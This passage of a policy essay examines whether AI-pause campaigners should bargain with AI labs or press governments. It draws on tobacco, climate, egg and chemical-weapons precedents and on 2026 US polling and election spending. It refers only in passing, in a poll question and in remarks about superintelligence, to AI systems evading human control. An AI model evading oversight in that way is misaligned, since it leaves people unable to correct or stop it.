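Supporters of the exemption have tried to pass it through more than one bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Representative Bob Latta offered similar language in the House. The Schiff–Banks bill was introduced on 23 July, and the legislative record in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since. Labs that agreed to slow down today would be relying on their lawyers' reading of the existing antitrust rules.

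### The Paris Call

Companies can still make joint promises that don't restrict what anybody builds. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", to use outside testing. The text has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

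A safety group replied that the call lacks any means of enforcement, The Next Web reported. That criticism is fair, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that testing isn't appropriate. Shared warnings could still be useful, since a lab that hears promptly about another's accident can check its own systems for the same fault. But the text that companies signed two and a half years after Seoul was weaker in one respect, because it omitted their Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks they couldn't control.

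### What a promise can cover

A company acting alone can let outside evaluators in, as Anthropic and OpenAI offered to do in September. It can also publish its test results, postpone its own training runs, and announce the conditions under which it would stop. Campaigners bargaining with one company could sensibly ask for these steps, preferably with dates and an outsider to judge compliance. Asking one company for a long halt makes less sense, because the halt would probably end once competitors pulled ahead. Da Rui and Fournes agree with Anthropic on this point, writing that pausing unilaterally is "no long-term answer".

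AI companies could produce a joint pause by themselves only by agreeing on a common limit and on ways to check it. They would need some legal protection in the United States, and every serious competitor would have to take part, including Chinese labs that Just Security puts only months behind. Even the Frontier Model Forum doesn't include Musk's SpaceXAI.

Only a state can fine a company that never agreed to slow down, force it to admit inspectors, or negotiate with another state about the companies there. Only a state can grant an antitrust exemption, so even a voluntary slowdown may need Congress. Governments can also act quickly. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable for 18 days because their capabilities worried officials.

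Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties supervise all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation that countries coordinate. Its disagreement with PauseAI is therefore less about whether companies can police themselves than about what governments should make them do. Da Rui and Fournes argue that governments should hurry, because limits on the labs will become harder to impose as governments build the labs' systems more deeply into public infrastructure.

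## What earlier movements gained and lost by bargaining with industry

The best-known sociological attempt to measure what protest groups get from their opponents is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson randomly selected 53 groups, including trade unions, reform societies and revolutionary parties, from the hundreds that challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945.

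Gamson asked two questions about each group. Did its opponent come to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, for example by consulting it or negotiating with it? And did the people it spoke for win new advantages, during the challenge or soon afterwards? As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, the answers combine into four outcomes. Gamson's counts were:

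| | Won new advantages | Won few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent accepted the group** | full response: 20 | co-optation: 5 |
| **Opponent did not accept it** | preemption: 6 | collapse: 22 |

Co-optation here means that an opponent recognises a group but gives it little of what it wanted. A preempted group gets much of what it wanted, but its opponent never recognises it.

Of the 25 accepted groups, 20 won new advantages, compared with 6 of the other 28. This is weaker evidence for seeking acceptance than it looks, because many of the groups were trade unions, and a union usually has to get the employer to recognise it before it can negotiate a wage rise. The counts also don't show whether acceptance came before success, since an employer may recognise a union because the union has just won a strike.

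What a group demanded mattered a great deal. Of Gamson's 53 groups, 16 wanted to displace their opponent, and only one of them won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, gives the example of early labour organisations, some of which won concessions from employers, while those that wanted workers to take over the companies failed. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, reanalysed Gamson's data with better statistics and also found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. Groups with many strong allies tended to do better.

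Some scholars dispute Gamson's other conclusions. Giugni describes a reanalysis by Jack Goldstone, who found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success and thought national crises mattered far more. Other critics pointed out that the sample was small and that one group's success could depend on another's. With only five co-opted groups, the study offers little evidence of how co-optation happens, and individual cases are more informative.

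### The tobacco settlement of 1997

By the middle of 1997, about 40 American states had sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and damaging internal documents were becoming public. Company executives had begun talks that April with state attorneys general and plaintiffs' lawyers. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids was the only public health advocate to take part.

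On 20 June the negotiators announced a deal. The companies would:

- pay $368.5 billion over 25 years
- give up billboards and cartoon characters
- let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate nicotine
- pay penalties if teenage smoking didn't fall on schedule

In return, they wanted Congress to bar class actions and punitive damages over their past conduct, and to cap what they could lose in court each year.

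The offer split the health movement. Myers's group and the American Cancer Society wanted to improve the deal in Congress. The American Lung Association and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights opposed any legal protection for the industry. They had support from two prominent doctors, the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and David Kessler, who had just left the FDA. Some advocates treated Myers as a traitor for taking part in the talks at all.

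Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the settlement raised the payments to about $516 billion and removed most of the companies' legal protection. The companies then abandoned the deal and spent around $40 million on advertisements against the bill. On 17 June 1998 its supporters got 57 votes to end debate in the Senate, three fewer than they needed, and the bill failed.

Five months later the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion. They accepted limits on advertising and raised prices to pay for the settlement, which probably discouraged some teenagers from smoking. But the settlement gave the FDA no authority over tobacco, and most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking.

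Michael Pertschuk, a longtime tobacco-control advocate, argued in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the movement had missed a historic opportunity by refusing to compromise. Those who had refused could answer that the companies never got the protection from lawsuits they wanted most, and that smokers kept suing them. But Congress didn't give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009, eleven years after the compromise failed, which was a long wait to regulate a product that kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 law, which forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright.

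Many governments took a harder line towards the industry. Under Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco-control treaty, adopted in 2003, member states must protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when regulating them requires it, and to do so openly. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

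A pause treaty could borrow this rule, and campaigners who think the labs shouldn't help write the law would probably want it to. But the guidelines' requirement of openness would suit AI better than a general presumption against contact. Health officials could learn most of what they needed to know about cigarettes without the companies' help, whereas a regulator checking a training run may need engineers who have carried one out. Article 5.3 is also based on the view that the tobacco industry's interests can't be reconciled with public health. Many people who fear superintelligence don't see such a conflict between AI companies and the public, because the companies also sell useful products.

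### The climate coalition of 2007

In January 2007 ten large companies, including General Electric, DuPont and Duke Energy, formed the US Climate Action Partnership with four environmental organisations. They wanted Congress to pass a cap-and-trade law, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. Jim Rogers, who ran Duke, liked to say that companies not at the table would be on the menu. He had reason to worry because Democrats had just taken control of Congress, and that April the Supreme Court ruled that the government could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law.

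The partners published a detailed blueprint in January 2009. It proposed cutting emissions by 80% by 2050 and, to keep the companies' support, making a large share of permits free in the early years. The National Wildlife Federation, which had joined after the launch, left because it thought the blueprint was too weak. A similar bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar quit the partnership in February 2010, and that July the Democrats gave up on the bill without a vote in the Senate.

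Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed the strategy in *Naming the Problem* (2013). She argued that the environmental organisations had expected business support to bring in moderate Republicans, while conservative media, think tanks and later the Tea Party were making it dangerous for any Republican to cooperate. The negotiators had written a complicated bill that few voters understood, and had built little support for it outside Washington. Skocpol contrasted this with the campaign for Barack Obama's health care law, which also bargained with industry but had a network of organisers across the country. For the next attempt, she recommended returning the money from permits to citizens as a dividend, so that they would have a reason to fight for the law.

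The climate blogger Joe Romm replied that she had let Obama off too lightly, since the president had put much less effort into the climate bill than into health care. Other defenders of the environmental groups pointed to the recession and to the 60 votes a bill needs in the Senate. These replies have some force, because several Democrats from coal states opposed the bill, and it's hard to see how more rallies in California would have changed their minds. Even the health care law, which had organisers behind it, only just passed.

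Skocpol makes a stronger case about what the companies contributed. Their support was supposed to bring in Republican votes, but it brought in very few. Some of the companies also belonged to trade associations that lobbied against the bill, so they could influence its wording while the associations tried to defeat it. An AI company could likewise endorse a pause in public and leave the lobbying against it to an industry group.

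### Cage-free eggs

Animal advocates tried bargaining with egg producers before they had much success with the companies that buy eggs. In July 2011 the Humane Society of the United States agreed with United Egg Producers, the main industry association, to ask Congress to require larger cages with perches and nests. In exchange, the Humane Society suspended its campaigns for ballot measures in Washington and Oregon. Cattle and pork producers, who feared that Congress would regulate them next, opposed the bill, and it never passed. The advocates had given up the threat of ballot measures in return for the egg industry's support, which wasn't enough to pass the bill.

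The later campaigns asked restaurants, caterers and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date. The Humane League and similar groups usually first wrote to a company privately. If it refused, they organised protests, contacted its executives and attacked its brand online. When it published a pledge, they stopped and often praised it. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years, and hundreds of other companies made similar pledges over the next few years.

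By 2025 the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition founded by The Humane League, reported that companies had kept about nine in ten of the pledges that had fallen due. That is a much better record than AI companies have on their voluntary commitments. But this is the campaigners' own count, it depends largely on what companies report, and it leaves out many of the biggest American pledges, which weren't due until the end of 2025. McDonald's met its pledge early, while Walmart fell well behind.

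Nationally, however, companies have not kept all their pledges. Cage-free hens rose from roughly a tenth of the American laying flock in the mid-2010s to a little over 40% in 2025, but keeping every pledge would have taken about 70%. State laws also account for part of the rise. California, for example, bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, including eggs from other states.

These campaigns succeeded partly because they targeted buyers. A restaurant chain can change its egg supplier and pay a bit more, while a farmer who keeps hens in cages has to rebuild the barn. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to press the businesses that buy models from the labs. They might agree to avoid a company that refused outside testing, for instance, but they would be less likely to agree never to buy a better model.

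### Inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for giving companies a place in treaty talks. Governments negotiated it in Geneva during the 1980s, when Iraq was using poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Western companies had supplied some of the ingredients, and the industry wanted to distance itself from the weapons. A ban would also have to cover civilian factories, because many chemicals used in weapons are used to make products such as pesticides, plastics and ink.

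Companies wanted to keep inspectors from learning their trade secrets. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade group, worked with negotiators on rules that companies could accept, and companies opened working plants for trial inspections. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban. The final treaty has an annex on confidentiality and lets a plant shield sensitive equipment during a surprise inspection, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

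States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Chemical companies had no vote on it, but they helped get it through the United States Senate, which approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. By then they also had a commercial reason to support it, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, so the inspections don't catch or deter everyone.

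The 1972 biological weapons treaty shows what can happen when an industry is less helpful. The treaty has no inspections. Governments tried to add them in the 1990s, but American drug companies worried about their trade secrets and objected to much of the plan. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. The companies were only partly responsible, because the government also doubted that inspectors could catch a hidden weapons programme. But nobody in the industry lobbied hard for the draft the way chemical makers had for the chemical weapons treaty.

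This precedent fits government-led talks, which PauseAI seems to mean by "the table". The chemical companies advised on how to check compliance with a ban that governments already wanted. They also had very little to lose from it, because hardly any of them made money from nerve gas.

### What a company can afford to grant

The successful campaigns asked for less than the tobacco and climate deals, which each tried to settle the future of a whole industry in a single law. A company can drop caged eggs or admit inspectors at some expense and inconvenience and still carry on its main business. Giugni reports that, among the groups Gamson studied, those with a single demand also did better than those with several.

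It also matters who controls the threat. The Humane League could start a protest and call it off, so a company that gave in got an end to the protest. In 1997 the tobacco companies mostly feared the states' lawsuits, which the attorneys general controlled. Once the bill failed, the companies could settle with the states and leave the health groups out. The environmental organisations in the climate partnership depended on the threat of regulation by a government they didn't control, and that threat faded as the Republicans recovered.

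A threat can also be unnecessary. Fuller describes a study of homeless people's organisations in which the successful groups either used disruption and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption and were in cities that already had an agency dealing with homelessness. Where politicians are already sympathetic, disruption can waste a group's resources and put off its allies.

Being able to check a promise doesn't explain which bargains succeeded. The climate and tobacco bills both failed even though officials could measure emissions from power stations and survey teenagers about smoking. Checking matters more after a deal is signed, as when campaigners could press Walmart about its egg pledge because the company had named a date and a percentage.

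A pause on AI is a single demand, but a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to their models, and investors value them on the expectation that the models will keep improving. For these companies, an indefinite pause comes close to what Gamson called displacement. Google, by contrast, could survive a pause comfortably because it makes most of its money from advertising.

A chief executive who accepted an indefinite pause might keep the company alive and still lose the job. The labs could go on selling their existing models, and if every competitor paused too, customers would have nowhere better to go. A lab might even make more money for a while, because training a frontier model is enormously expensive. But investors have paid for much faster growth than a pause would allow, and AI companies have signed contracts for data centres on the assumption that this growth will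 come.

Industries have given up products under pressure, usually when they had other revenue or were compensated. DuPont came to support an international ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements. In 2018 the German government set up a coal commission that included energy companies, trade unions, scientists and environmental groups such as Greenpeace. In January 2019, 27 of its 28 voting members backed an end to coal power by 2038 at the latest. The government later agreed to pay two companies, RWE and LEAG, about €4.35 billion for closing their lignite plants and mines.

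LEAG's business was almost entirely lignite, and its agreement to stop shows that a company can agree to give up its main business. But it agreed after the state had decided to phase out coal, and it was given nearly two decades and a great deal of public money. PauseAI wants a halt within a few years at most. Paying AI companies to stop might be cheap compared with a catastrophe, but a movement that calls them reckless would find this awkward to propose. These cases give little reason to expect that a lab would stop frontier training for campaigners who offered only good publicity and an end to protests.

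### Capturing the critics

Companies can also try to win over critics one at a time, with money or access. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, one of America's largest environmental groups, took more than $25 million from people connected with the gas industry, mostly from Chesapeake Energy. It used the money to campaign against coal, the main competitor of gas. Members didn't learn of the donations until 2012, after a new director, Michael Brune, had stopped them. The campaign against coal did a lot of good, which is part of why the money was easy to accept. But the money gave the club a reason to be less critical of gas just as drilling was spreading across the country.

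AI safety groups may soon face similar offers. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, employees who own some could become very large donors. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's essay, one donor was already looking for groups that wouldn't shortly be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought PauseAI US might qualify because Elmore condemns people who work there. Donors who hold Anthropic shares may sincerely want AI to be safe, but a pause would probably make those shares worth less, and a group that depends on their donations will know it. Humans in Control's donation rule doesn't remove this problem, because it still lets lab staff give.

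Access is harder to judge than money. In the same discussion, an AI policy advocate complained that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. If attending the same event as lab staff counts as capture, the word applies to almost everyone who works on AI policy and is no longer useful.

Gamson's two questions, about acceptance and advantages, give a better test. A critic who meets a lab's executives has gained some acceptance, and it is fair to ask a year later what the lab did differently. The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman offered to let in would also gain acceptance, through access to a lab's models and staff. That access becomes an advantage for the public only if the evaluators can publish what they find, or if a bad finding delays a model. If neither happens, the offer will look a lot like co-optation, even if the companies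 meant it sincerely.

### Capturing a mass movement

Advocates of quiet diplomacy fear that the public movement itself will be captured, and they cite a good example, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created the commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads, after American farmers and merchants had complained for years about their rates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish it. He thought it could be made very useful to the railroads, because it satisfied the public demand for supervision while barely supervising them.

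The Interstate Commerce Commission served industry at some times and fought it at others, so its history only partly supports critics of PauseAI. After Congress strengthened it in 1906 and 1910, the commission refused the railroads some of the higher rates they asked for, and some historians think this starved them of money. Congress put it in charge of trucking in 1935, and for decades it protected established trucking companies by making it hard for new ones to enter.

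A commenter under the essay by da Rui and Fournes objected more strongly that the railroads had gained influence over a regulator, which can happen to any regulator, whether a mass movement demanded it or a few experts arranged it privately. The example is therefore a warning about regulation in general, and people who pursue a treaty through quiet diplomacy need an answer to it too. The LessWrong user who had passed on the worry replied that the danger might still be greater for a public movement, which may be true, but the railroad example doesn't show it.

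The same commenter argued that even a captured regulator would be better than none, since a cartel that shut everyone else out would at least slow the race. That's too optimistic. If the danger is a superintelligence nobody can control, a single protected company could still build one. That company might also be harder to stop than several competing ones, because the law would protect it and it could describe its work as safety research.

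Da Rui and Fournes list capture among the ways their movement, PauseAI, could fail, though they rate it as reversible. They watch for chapters that drift from the core message and for outsiders who join to redirect the movement. Chapters have to follow a charter and a code of conduct, and PauseAI can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the name.

In the comments da Rui added that PauseAI isn't trying to build another Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against inequality, which she sees as a shapeless crowd with a shared grievance but no clear demand. She wants a "tamper-evident" demand, meaning one so clear that everybody would notice if somebody changed it. She also wants support from across the political spectrum, and power divided between the centre and the chapters so that nobody can take over the movement by capturing one of them.

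A director of PauseAI Australia described raising a volunteer's idea at a meeting of national chapters. The volunteer had suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would consider how much a company adds to catastrophic risk. The director said that within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could use such a scheme to look responsible without changing anything, and gave examples of greenwashing.

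That's encouraging, though it is one meeting, and no company had yet put real money or effort into fooling anyone. Some of the safeguards may also increase the risk of co-option. Gamson found that groups with a more formal, bureaucratic structure were more likely to succeed but also more likely to be co-opted. An opponent can negotiate much more easily with an organisation that has a chief executive and a board than with a crowd. Gamson counted only five co-opted groups, which is too few to prove much. Still, PauseAI has just replaced a loose leadership of about twenty people with a small professional team, so it should expect more invitations.

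The larger gap is that most of PauseAI's safeguards protect PauseAI itself. If something like the railroads' experience happened with AI, the trouble would come after the treaty, inside the body that enforces it. A revocable licence to use PauseAI's name would not help there. For this part of the problem, Da Rui would ask policy groups to search every serious proposal for ways to subvert it before anyone campaigns for it. An exemption for "safe" research would be an obvious place to start, especially if the companies help decide what counts as safe. Campaigners would also have to stay organised after winning, because the companies would be talking to the regulator every week.

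## Does public pressure change AI policy?

Campaigners who can't get a pause by bargaining with the labs have to get it from governments, and public opinion is their best means of persuading them. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, yet no government has made the labs slow down. This is partly because people who dislike the pace of AI don't necessarily want a halt, and very few of them consider AI their most important issue.

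### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the American adults surveyed thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. They came from a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes the result more trustworthy than one from internet volunteers.

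September's news seems to have changed few minds about whether AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought it was in February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll with *The Economist* around 1 June. The polls aren't perfectly comparable, because Pew's respondents could also say they weren't sure, and 16% did. But both found a majority well before the lab leaders asked for a slowdown.

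Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", 74% said no and 13% said yes. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

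Support for a pause is much less stable. In the summer of 2025 the polling company Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place", and 67% were in favour (Verasight, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). That October, the Future of Life Institute (2025), one of PauseAI's funders, reported that just under two-thirds of the adults in its survey supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe.

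Neither question offered a milder policy as an alternative. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that has pressed for AI regulation, did offer one when it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (full wording in its *AI Toplines*, 2026). One option was a ban, "for the time being", on building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research had proved such systems safe. Some questions set this ban against no regulation at all, and others against compulsory safety measures, or "guardrails".

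| Pollster | Question | For the halt | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Temporary pause: support or oppose? | 67% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban or guardrails? | 21% | 66% |

The same ban won by 46 points against one alternative and lost by 45 against another. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. That fits the headline of a September 2026 CBS News poll report, *Will AI harm humans?*, which says Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

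Campaigners for a pause could fairly object to how the institute described the guardrails. The guardrails would have to stop AI "from evading human control", and PauseAI wants a pause because nobody knows how to guarantee that. A respondent who believed the description could choose safety without giving anything up. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't given the other side. Still, many voters seem to accept the condition that PauseAI wants to impose without accepting that it requires a ban today.

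It is harder to win public support for a treaty than for domestic rules. After reading arguments for and against, 55% of the institute's respondents supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26% opposed it. The question was about standards in general, and a treaty that stopped American labs from training new models would presumably meet more resistance, especially once opponents asked whether China would comply.

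### A low priority

In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who had just lost a race for Congress after the AI industry spent heavily against him. Bores had reason to want AI to rank higher, which makes the finding more believable. His poll also found that voters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. This supports the case for mobilising the public, though the alternative offered was one that few people would choose.

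AI's ranking may be improving. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people in January and placed AI 29th out of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. AI was still far from being a top issue at the midterm elections on 3 November. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

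### Whose wishes become law

Even large majorities often fail to get the policies they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those with high incomes, recorded the positions of the main interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

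Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. But when their statistical model also included affluent people and interest groups, the effect of average citizens fell almost to zero (0.03), compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

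Critics mostly attacked the first result. Average and affluent Americans agree about most things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 proposals. Affluent Americans got their way on 53% of those and average Americans on 47%, a gap too small to suggest an oligarchy. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical model would understate the influence of average citizens even if they had a lot of it. Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too don't have much power.

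The bias towards the status quo is less controversial and probably matters more for AI. A pause is a large change that well-organised companies oppose, so a favourable poll doesn't make it likely. The same bias helps campaigners block new laws that the industry wants.

Public attention can weaken AI companies' influence over policy. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how several countries regulated corporate takeovers. He argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise, but that managers lost much of this advantage when voters started to care. On this account, making AI a higher priority for voters would do more for a pause than persuading another 10% of them that development is too fast.

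### What politicians notice in a protest

Protest is one way to show politicians that people care. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested this in *Demonstrating Power* (2017) with Belgian national and regional politicians, whereas most protest experiments use ordinary citizens. Each politician watched a television news report about a demonstration. The researchers edited the reports to vary how respectable the protesters seemed, whether they agreed with one another, how many came, and how committed they were.

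The size and unity of a demonstration had the most effect. Politicians who saw a larger or more united demonstration thought the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more inclined to act. These effects were smaller than those of the politicians' existing views. The researchers also measured what politicians said they would do after watching a short film, not what they did in parliament.

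Stronger evidence that turnout matters comes from the Tea Party, the American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, when the movement held rallies across the country, with places where it stayed dry. Which places got rain was more or less a matter of chance. Where it was dry, more people protested, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms, and members of Congress later voted more conservatively.

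The movement against AI development is small and divided. Its largest march drew 300 people, and its October walkout brought about two dozen to OpenAI. Weeks before the walkout, PauseAI had publicly disowned the leaders of PauseAI US. Unlike the Tea Party, the movement also has no obvious home in either major party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. A candidate from either party could therefore take up the cause, but until one does, people who are angry about AI have no obvious candidate to vote for.

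### Which warnings move people

If turnout matters, campaigners need to know what motivates people to take part. In the Social Change Lab trial, environmental harms scored 100 for willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38, and extinction, which came last, 14. The scale appears to be relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

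Some critics also worry that extinction warnings distract from harms people already suffer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the bigger concern throughout.

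The two studies are compatible because one measured worry and the other measured willingness to act. PauseAI can talk about extinction without weakening people's concern about jobs or deepfakes, but it will probably recruit fewer people than a campaign about electricity bills would.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that a broader campaign would be worthwhile. According to Transformer, he thinks the safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He expects demands that attract many people, such as a moratorium on data centres, to displace the risk of extinction from the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the constituencies that get involved will shape the law.

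McCoy is right that staying away doesn't keep other people's demands out of a bill. But Social Change Lab's results don't refute Leicht's argument either, since the petition was for regulation rather than a pause. The trial also measured average willingness, but a group such as Humans in Control needs a few thousand people who will still be volunteering in two years. A message that doesn't motivate most people could still keep those few volunteering, though nobody seems to have tested this.

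### The vote of 99 to 1

The AI industry's clearest defeat in Congress so far came in 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for some federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She abandoned the deal within about a day, after opponents said the exceptions were too weak. Without her the moratorium was probably going to lose, so its supporters had little reason to go on record for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

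Many groups can claim some credit for defeating the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it, the governors because they didn't want Washington to take away their states' powers. Children's safety groups opposed it, and so did musicians in Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, who wanted to keep a state law against imitating their voices with AI. Steve Bannon campaigned against it from the right. AI safety groups lobbied too, but people who wanted a pause were a small part of this coalition. The coalition won because its members could agree on stopping one clause without agreeing on what should replace it.

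Public opinion was on their side. In an AI Policy Institute poll a year later, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. After losing, supporters of the ban tried and failed to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing them.

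### Money in the 2026 midterms

The industry also tried to make politicians afraid to regulate it. Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend without limit if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

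Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores, the committee's main target, lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, though candidates lose primaries for many reasons. His defeat did not get the committee a friendlier policy. Lasher has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The committee even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

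Rival committees that favour AI safety rules were raising money quickly. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First gave another $3 million to a committee backing Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047, in his race for Congress.

Public First's main corporate backer is Anthropic, which gave $20 million to its advocacy arm. Some of the most visible electoral pressure for AI regulation therefore comes from a frontier lab and from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. This should trouble campaigners who think people at AI companies should have no more say than other voters, because these donors have much more. The money also supports candidates who want safety rules, which usually fall well short of a pause.

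Staff had a more direct effect at OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin say Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from employees. The donation was about three times what the committee spent against Bores. Its withdrawal is some of the better evidence for treating lab staff as potential allies.

Hashim and Irwin are too confident in concluding that voters overwhelmingly want regulation and that no amount of money can overcome this. Leading the Future and its affiliates still had more than $20 million, and money is most useful on issues that voters rank near the bottom. About 7 in 10 midterm voters name the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, so a win or loss in November is also weak evidence of what a constituency thinks about AI.

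### What pressure has blocked and enacted

Opponents of the industry have been better at stopping laws than at passing them. Only the Senate had to reject the moratorium to keep it out of the budget bill, while a new federal law must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's support.

Some states have enacted AI rules. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a version of the RAISE Act that December. Neither law stops a company from training AI models. Public concern probably helped, but SB 53 also followed the advice of an expert panel Newsom had appointed, and Anthropic endorsed it, so it's weak evidence that public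 pressure can overcome company opposition.

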